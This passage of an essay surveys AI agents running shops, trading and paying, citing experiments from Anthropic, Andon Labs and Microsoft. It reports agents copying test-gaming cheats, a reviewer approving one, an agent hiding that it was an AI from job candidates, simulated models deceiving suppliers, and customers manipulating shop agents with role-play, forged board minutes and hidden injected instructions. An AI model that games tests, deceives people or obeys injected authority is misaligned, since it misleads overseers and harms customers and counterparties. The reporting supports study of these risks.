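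Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the standards of the tester study. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, although nearly all of them could see that the reviewer had rejected it. One likely reason is that rejected code still shows how to pass the test. Reversing an earlier approval helped only partly, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file stated that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalized the cheat.

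Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents that had at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 cheated. Cheating did carry over when agents kept the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file.

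Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early, holding cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A supervisor's wrong approval can therefore do more damage than the bad work it lets through. If the review agent at the veterinary-software firm accepts a shortcut, later coding agents may find it in the firm's code and treat it as standard practice.

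Vaid's percentages don't indicate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass, and most experiments started with a planted cheat. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which models to use, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

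Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see and so can't write code to fit. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might also stop other agents from learning them, but nobody has tested that.

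## Can an agent run a business?

A coding agent's supervisor can compare the code with the request, but an agent that runs a business starts with little more than an instruction to make a profit. It has to decide what to sell, who to hire and how much to spend. It also takes on production, monitoring and exchange at once, because running a shop involves serving customers, keeping track of staff and stock, and buying from suppliers.

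Most of the public experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup with about ten employees and a commercial interest in the experiments. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the company opened a waitlist in September 2026 for Pion, the platform that runs Andon's own businesses. Publicity therefore helps Andon even when an agent fails, and an amusing failure may attract more publicity than a steady profit.

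### An office shop that lost money

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over the messaging program Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

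Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for harmful ones. But it missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Tungsten cubes became popular after an employee jokingly asked for one, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

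Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March it began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after a day or so, and Anthropic never found out what triggered the episode.

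Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a database of customers and orders. It still had to check with a person before it bought anything. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions.

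The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity took another form. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the supervisor.

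A simple procedure helped more. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and weeks with a loss became rare. The business also expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and employees were getting tired of haggling, so the procedure may not explain all of the improvement.

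Even with better tools, the agents didn't know when to be suspicious or ask for advice. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law either, but most would know not to offer a security guard in California $10 an hour, which is well below the minimum wage. Claudius made that offer after a customer reported thefts.

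### Journalists against the shopkeeper

In November 2025, Anthropic offered a similar machine to The Wall Street Journal, where columnist Joanna Stern looked after it for three weeks. According to her account, which To Vima republished, the machine had no sensors or locks. Stern had to receive deliveries, stock the shelves and record the inventory.

Claudius kept to its rules while it had only a few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

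After a week, Anthropic installed the newer version with Seymour Cash, which at first refused such requests. The journalist who had told the Soviet story then produced forged board minutes. According to them, the board had suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. That may be part of the reason, but *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had found no clear link in simulation between a full context window and an agent's breakdowns. A simpler explanation is that the agents had no reliable way to check who had authority over them, whereas a human manager who received those minutes could have phoned the owner.

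The journalists were trying to break the machine, with Anthropic's encouragement, and few ordinary customers would write 140 messages to get a free snack. But it could take only one persistent customer to find a trick that works and share it with others. A minimum price in the payment software would have prevented most of the losses, however persuasive the customer, but it would also have given the agent less authority.

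### A boutique in San Francisco

By April 2026, Andon considered running vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. It gave $100,000, a credit card and the goal of making a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude.

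Luna chose the products, set the prices, designed the branding and commissioned a mural. The shop, Andon Market, sells art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and fancy food. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell some candidates it was an AI, because it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job.

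People were more involved than some early coverage suggested. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon, told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which Andon had to sign. Moneywise repeats the quotation but also reports that Andon's staff approve significant purchases. Fortune (2026) repeated Petersson's description of businesses with zero human "decision-makers", but noted that Andon is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post under Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

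Other early reports were less favorable. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) compared the shop to any other boutique with "mediocre home decor". Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one problem in its title, and Particle's *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* mentions a day when Luna forgot to schedule a worker. Still, Luna hired staff, found suppliers and opened a real shop, which would have been far beyond the first Claudius. The favorable reports are good evidence that an agent can set up a shop with someone else's money, but they came too early to show whether it could earn the money back.

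In August the shop made headlines for dismissing a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. The headlines therefore overstated the agent's role, and Andon, as the legal employer, would have been responsible for the decision anyway. Dismissal for that much lateness is hardly harsh, and a human manager would probably have remembered the policy and acted sooner.

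In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon, and admitted that reporting on it helped the company.

### A visit in September

A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited on a weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers. The article, which Slashdot quotes, compares the stock to joke Christmas presents. The reporter wanted a soda, but the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it and pointed to a telephone. Luna answered, misheard the brand name and said the shop didn't sell lollipops.

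Screens in the shop displayed its sales to the dollar. Luna had about $60,000 left of its $100,000. Some of the other $40,000 must have gone on opening costs such as the mural and the first stock, so it wasn't all a running loss. But the shop was still losing money every day, because its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model that managed it.

A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", while the AI, Luna, has a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also kept asking the clerk to remove a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover built into the floor. The clerk sometimes ignores requests to check the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff need time off. About an hour into his shift that day, two people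 had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

The early reports and SFGate's can both be accurate, because Luna can do many of a manager's tasks and still run a bad business. SFGate visited for only one afternoon, but the sales figures covered five months, during which the shop received far more free publicity than an ordinary boutique, including coverage on the front page of The New York Times.

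By December the shop had a newer model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 and the sum $26,247.21 on the counter screen. The sum could be read in two ways, and neither would be a sign of recovery. If it is what the shop has sold since April, sales average about $800 a week. If it is the money Luna has left, the balance has fallen by another $34,000 since September.

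### The café in Stockholm

Andon opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona found the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits. Andon provided the lease and the starting money. Human baristas make the coffee, and customers can order from them or from Mona.

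Mona was better at paperwork than at managing the kitchen. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. The fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilos of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon's report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

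Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. It had been open only a few weeks, and any new café spends heavily at the start. According to Distill Intelligence, Mona also lost money on one event it held for exposure. That could be sensible marketing for a new business, but it was risky with so little money left.

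### A better record in simulation

Agents do much better when they run a business in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, which Andon released in February 2025, a model manages an imaginary vending machine. The better models at the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or got stuck in a long tangent from which it rarely recovered.

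The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, emails them, negotiates prices and moves stock into the machine. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance averaged over several runs. The table combines the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with three results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

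| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model's thirtyfold return is about a quarter of that. An ordinary shopkeeper might make much less than $63,000, since the estimate assumes a good strategy.

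Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index by a wide margin, ranked only 12th when Andon tested it in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026) that the model knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and haggled weakly. The low score may therefore partly reflect how the model reacts to being tested, which would make it a poor guide to how the model will run Luna's shop.

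Some of the simulated profit also comes from conduct that a real business couldn't get away with for long. All three models that Andon tested in September deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier would stop delivering or sue. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier Claude model that considered withholding money from customers because they were only "part of the simulation".

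### Why the profits disappear in a real shop

The simulated business is much easier to keep solvent. Its location costs $2 a day, it has no employees, and customers arrive according to a formula based on price, season and weather. Andon Market is open 56 hours a week. If one clerk costs $30 an hour and the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would need to sell $60 worth of goods an hour, or $3,360 a week, to cover the clerk. Rent and computing costs would add to that. An agent could buy all its stock at good prices and still lose money if too few customers buy anything.

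The simulation also supplies accurate information. When a delivery arrives, the software adds it to the inventory. In a real shop, the agent depends on photographs and on what people tell it, and either can mislead it. A model's score is also averaged across runs, so one disastrous run matters less than it would in a real shop, which gets only one.

The real businesses lost money for different reasons. Poor judgment explains the underpriced cubes and most of Mona's strange orders, since a competent manager would look up the price of tungsten or notice that a kitchen has no stove. Better models and fixed procedures have already reduced such mistakes. At The Wall Street Journal, most of the damage came from customers who exploited the agent. Few experienced human managers would stop charging because of a rule they had never heard of, although they fall for fraud too. SFGate's description of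 Andon Market suggests that its losses came from having too few customers.

A human manager might well have struggled with that shop too. Andon chose a physical store in an expensive district, and a boutique selling prints and candles has to compete with online shops that don't pay that rent. But Luna picked the stock, so it was partly responsible for the weak idea. Having customers phone an AI to buy a soda makes sense for a demonstration, but a manager who only wanted to sell soda would let the shop's clerk do it. To separate the effects of Luna's decisions from those of the setup, Andon could give an experienced shopkeeper the same lease and budget and compare the results.

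In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also come up with the business ideas themselves, then try to make money from them in the real world. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display had lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made 12 between them. New businesses often lose money at first, and these had risked very little. But they had no shop rent to pay, and their main problem, like Luna's, was that hardly anyone wanted to buy what they sold.

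## Can agents trade with each other on people's behalf?

The agents that ran Andon's shops sold mostly to people. When customers have agents too, software can handle both sides of a sale, and the people involved may not hear about it until the deal is done. Anthropic tried this with its own staff in December 2025.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for personal belongings in the company's San Francisco office. Sixty-nine volunteers each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer's answers became the instructions for their own Claude agent.

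The agents then traded on Slack. A program picked agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal when picked. They had no script for haggling and never asked their owners to approve anything. In the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

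A few of the deals were odd. The snowboard went to someone who already owned an identical one. In another deal, one agent made up a story about moving into a new home while arranging with another agent for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

### What a better agent was worth

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know which copy was real, or how the copies differed, until they completed a survey.

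People completed about two more deals with an agent running Opus, the stronger model, than with one running Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in fewer than six deals per market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

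These price estimates cover only completed deals. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the gap may come from Opus agents being better at finding keen buyers rather than at haggling, but the owner gains either way.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this somewhat conflicts with other research, in which people's instructions affected how well their agents performed. If the result holds up, people with weaker agents can't make up for the disadvantage by telling them to bargain harder.

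### Would people notice a bad agent?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

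The survey is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. About 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be distinguishable from chance, so the survey could have missed a real preference. If the two ends of the fairness scale represent the buyer and the seller, Haiku's poor sales and poor purchases would also pull the average in opposite directions and cancel out. Few people would care about losing $2.50 on a second-hand book, but someone who lost 12% on a house might look into it. On the other hand, these participants could compare four versions of the same market, whereas people ordinarily see only one result and don't know what a better agent would have achieved.

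If people can't tell how well their agents bargain, competition won't reliably reward good agents. A company could save money by quietly giving customers a weaker model, and those customers would have no reason to leave. Employers have a similar problem when applicants exaggerate their skills, but they can usually judge the work later. The owner of a negotiating agent may never find out whether it got a good deal, so people would need independent tests of how well different agents bargain.

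People who know that some agents are stronger than others have a reason to pay for the strongest one available, but much of the advantage would cancel out if both sides did so. Anthropic estimates that switching both agents from Haiku to Opus changes the average price by only about 23 cents, and both owners pay more for computing. People lose out if they can't afford to switch or don't know that they should.

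Anthropic calls this a pilot experiment, and the conditions favored cooperation. The volunteers worked for an AI company, spent their employer's money and traded with colleagues they would see again. Every agent was a version of Claude, and nobody had much reason to cheat. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but they are not typical customers. Still, the experiment shows that agents can find partners, agree on prices and close deals for real goods without human help.

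### Restaurants that try to cheat

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied less friendly sellers in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer and business had its own agent. A customer's agent could search for businesses, send messages and pay, while a business's agent could answer questions and make offers.

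Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacked anything was worth nothing to the customer. The benefit of a purchase was therefore

benefit = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, with live music. The meal is then worth $40, so paying $18 at a restaurant with a band yields a benefit of $22. Paying $15 at one without a band loses $15. An agent that looked only at prices would often make that mistake, so it had to ask the restaurants.

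The agents mostly did this well. Even with ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models outperformed a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the system gave them the three best matches to start with, some came close to the best possible result.

Customers did worse when agents had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 was set to do very little reasoning. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. According to Microsoft's research summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but the total benefit still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. These models couldn't make use of the advantage agents are supposed to have over people, which is the ability to consider every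 option.

A likely reason is that the agents seldom waited for a second offer. When three businesses made offers, every model that bought anything chose the first to arrive 60–100% of the time. The third offer often had almost no chance. The percentages seem to be based on about 15 choices per model, which is enough to show a strong habit but not to rank the models. The habit does no harm if the offers are equally good. In a real market, though, a restaurant could win more customers by answering a second faster than by cooking better food. The market's operator could remove that advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and presenting them together.

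Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses use their descriptions to manipulate customers' agents. Some claimed awards they hadn't won or invented thousands of satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hid instructions to the customer's agent in the text. The danger depends heavily on which agent a customer uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions fooled GPT-4o and two smaller open models so easily that the cheating business often received every payment.

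These experiments compared agents with simple rules and a perfect choice, and no people took part. Many people also settle for the first acceptable restaurant they find. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, David Rothschild, an economist who also worked on Magentic Marketplace, complains that researchers often measure agents against an all-knowing ideal instead of the flawed human they would replace.

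### Newer models as sellers

The models in the Microsoft study are more than a year old, and repeating the first-offer test on current models would show whether they have learned to wait. The businesses in that study also couldn't learn from experience, because the market was the same every time. Newer experiments let sellers adapt. In *Toolflation* (2026), five models sold software tools to buying agents in 20 test markets in September 2026 and could revise the tools' descriptions between sales. Each model rewrote them on 77–100% of its turns. The market rejected 1,635 of Claude Opus 5's submissions under its length rules, an average of more than two per turn.

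The paper's title calls this "spontaneous generative engine optimization", which means tailoring text so that AI systems will pick it. The number of rewrites suggests that a selling agent will put a lot of effort into its wording, and that buyers' agents will have to cope with that even when nobody is lying. It doesn't show how often a worse tool won.

Selling agents may also be getting quicker to react. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had models set prices in repeated auctions, with a sudden change in the market at round 30. Claude Opus 4.5 treated its first loss after the change as an anomaly and adjusted two or three rounds later than its successor, Opus 4.6.

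### Why cheap bargaining could change what firms do

The economic case for letting agents trade goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist. A business could have no employees and buy each piece of work from whoever offered the best price, but it would have to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the suppliers kept to them. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. A company will do a job itself if that is cheaper than the supplier's price plus the transaction costs.

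Agents could do many of these tasks very cheaply. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues therefore expect a significant shift in what companies make for themselves and what they buy.

Suppose the veterinary-software firm needs its reminders in Spanish. A translator charges $300, but finding one and agreeing on terms takes the owner four hours, which she values at $50 an hour, bringing the total to $500. A bilingual employee could do the job in $400 worth of working time, so the firm keeps it in-house. If an agent can find and hire the translator for $10, the total falls to $310 and the firm hires the translator instead.

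The same technology can also bring work back inside the firm. If an agent can translate the reminders well for $5, the owner doesn't need a translator, however easy it is to hire one. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents are worth using only if they save more on searching and bargaining than people spend on controlling and checking them. So the argument gives good reason to expect a change in which work firms do themselves and which they buy, but not to expect smaller firms in general.

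Agents could also make some trades worthwhile that nobody bothers with now. An agent's time costs little, so it can collect dozens of quotes at once or spend more than a year haggling over a summer rental. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first in markets where they already pay a human agent or use a large matching platform, such as housing and job search. Within those markets, they expect people to hand over the simpler decisions first. Selling a house is simpler than buying one, because a seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, some hard to put into words.

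Rothschild agrees that this is a plausible start, but thinks tiny purchases could bring the larger change. A program might pay a fraction of a cent for a single fact, a sale so small that no person would spend time on it. These sales need websites and payment systems built for agents, which some companies are now developing.

### Crowded markets and hidden prices

Easier bargaining can also make a market worse by causing what Shahidi and colleagues call congestion. Suppose 200 people each apply for five jobs, and then agents let each of them apply for 100. The number of jobs hasn't changed, but employers have 20 times as many applications to read. An application also no longer shows that someone particularly wants the job. Each applicant is right to use an agent, since everyone else does, yet applicants as a group may be worse off.

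One remedy is to charge for what used to be free. A job board could take a small fee per application, which would hardly bother someone who applies for five jobs. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets those sites charge AI programs for reading their pages.

Prices won't necessarily fall, either. Shops' prices largely didn't converge when the web made them easier to compare, although many economists had expected them to in its early days. Sellers can make prices hard to compare, for example by moving part of a hotel's rate into a fee that appears only at the end of booking. Agents that compare thousands of hotels would give sellers even more reason to do this. A good agent may find the fee, but the hotel may also use an agent to find better ways to hide it. Sellers could also charge a customer more if the customer's agent reveals how much they are willing to pay.

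Much depends on who supplies the agent. People could bring their own or use one supplied by the shop or platform, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented bowling shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and knows the platform's products well, but it may steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most. Customers' own agents can compare rival platforms, which gives the platforms a reason to block them. One of the chapter's five authors works for Amazon, which has a large stake in this question.

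Rothschild expects people to eventually bring their own agents, but only if those agents can talk directly to businesses' agents. Many agents now click through websites designed for people, which he considers unsustainable because businesses try to stop it. If the large platforms block outside agents from reaching their sellers, the platforms will keep most of the gains.

### Should agents have a separate market?

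Trade between agents can go wrong faster than people can react. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) fear that a similar crash could begin among AI agents and spread to everyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues describe markets where agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy". They distinguish these markets by whether somebody designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. Microsoft's simulated market was designed and sealed, so no real restaurant lost money when an agent chose badly. Project Deal was also designed, but it was permeable because real snowboards changed hands. Tomašev and colleagues expect most agent trade to be unplanned and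 permeable, with agents simply joining the existing economy.

One proposal is to design a boundary between the agents' market and the ordinary economy. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If the agents' market crashed, the supervisors could limit how much of the damage spread to the ordinary economy. A completely sealed market would be useless, since an agent that wins a hotel room for its owner needs a real hotel to honor the booking. No single company can create the boundary, because each gains by connecting its agents to paying customers, even if they would all be safer with some separation.

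A sealed market also needs something worth trading, and a currency won't create an economy unless agents need what it buys. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six agents in a closed world where they had to spend "energy" to keep going. The agents could transfer energy but not earn it, and they made no transfers. In 12 other worlds, where agents could earn energy by solving a limited number of cybersecurity problems, they made 86 transfers, including loans. Only one world had no work, so this comparison is weak. But in another four worlds, where running out of energy no longer mattered, agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds where it did matter.

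### How an agent pays

Existing payment systems connect agents directly to the human economy. The owner must first define what the agent may buy. AP2, a payment protocol from Google, records this in a digitally signed "mandate", which might allow the agent to spend up to $150 on running shoes. The agent can then pay by card or in a digital currency.

PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a system in which the agent gives the shop a token, a substitute number linked to the customer's chosen card. The shop's bank then asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. If the issuing bank approves, the two banks settle later, as they do for any card purchase. Mastercard doesn't expect people to give agents unlimited spending power at first, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*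 (2026).

Cards work poorly for purchases of a cent or less. The most widely used alternative is x402, named after a long-unused web status code for "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose the veterinary-software firm wants an agent to check whether pet owners' phone numbers still work, and a supplier charges one cent per number.

1. The owner puts $20 into a digital wallet for the agent and limits what it may spend. The money is usually in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar.
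2. The agent sends a phone number to the supplier's server.
3. The server returns the 402 code with the price and the address to pay.
4. The agent signs an authorization for the payment. No money has moved yet.
5. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the network's fee.
6. The ledger records the transfer, which settles the payment, and the supplier sends the result.

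The signature shows only that the wallet's holder authorized the payment, not that the purchase was sensible or that the supplier delivered anything. A card customer can dispute a charge through the bank, but an x402 facilitator only passes payments on and never refunds them. Whether the owner is legally bound by a deal the agent should not have made is a separate question.

### How much do agents really buy?

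The largest figures for agent commerce include sales that AI only influenced. State of AI reports that Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, attributed $262 billion of online sales in the 2025 holiday season to AI and agents, about 20% of the world total. That figure may include headphones that someone bought themselves after asking a chatbot about them.

Surveys provide more direct evidence, but their results depend on who responds. Ecommerce Guide cites one survey in which 26% of US shoppers who use AI say they let it complete a purchase. In another it cites, only 16% of respondents would allow this, even with their permission. Neither survey gives the number or value of the purchases.

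The largest count of actual payments comes from China. Ant Group reported that AI Pay, part of its Alipay payment app, handled more than 120 million transactions between February 5 and 11, 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *120 Million AI Pay Transactions in a Single Week*. If that is right, many people have paid through an AI system. But this is the company's own figure for a single week, and it doesn't show how much the AI decided, since a customer may pick a drink and ask the assistant only to pay for it.

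Independent researchers can check x402 payments because the ledger is public. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined every x402 payment made between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026 on Base, the main blockchain in the study. It found 136.7 million payments totaling $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

Most of these payments weren't ordinary purchases. Tiny, identical payments at regular intervals are usually a sign of fake trading, but real agents make them too, so Ling and colleagues instead traced whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. In 21% of the payments, it provably did not. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. Another 64% of the payments moved between linked wallets. One operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to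 the operator's central wallet, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Only 15% of the payments went to anyone apparently unconnected with the payer.

Faking activity is cheap because the facilitators cover the network fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. An operator who wants to look popular, or to collect a reward tied to activity, can therefore circulate the same few dollars repeatedly.

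After removing payments that were provably fake, Ling and colleagues put the genuine total at no more than $20.3 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a service listed in the main public catalog. The true figure could be anywhere between roughly $670 and $72,000 a day, since some real suppliers aren't in the catalog. Even the genuine payments may not all come from AI agents, because ordinary programs can use x402 too.

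Suppliers have found few customers. The catalog listed about 25,000 services on Base, but these belonged to only 811 recipients, and 249 of them had ever earned $10 or more. Only about half of the websites behind the listings still responded with a request for payment.

Card companies have far more customers to offer, but agents have brought them little business so far. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Yet *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agents still made few purchases over the network and that Visa saw more promise in sales between businesses. OpenAI has dropped Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, according to the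 market-research report *Agentic Commerce 2026*. But it is still pursuing shopping, and by November it had formed a new partnership with Mastercard (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

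## Why might people stay involved even when agents are cheaper?

A veterinary-software firm's agent can pay a supplier one cent to find out whether a pet owner's phone number still works. Having an employee call the number to verify the answer costs 50 cents, assuming the call takes a minute and the employee earns $30 an hour. The firm's owner will therefore check a few answers at most and trust the rest.

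In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. They argue that as agents get cheaper, useful output will be limited by how much of it people can check. The paper supports its assumptions with examples rather than measurements.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the model, the cost of having an agent do a task is

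*c*ₐ = *H* / (*K*(*A* + *P*)).

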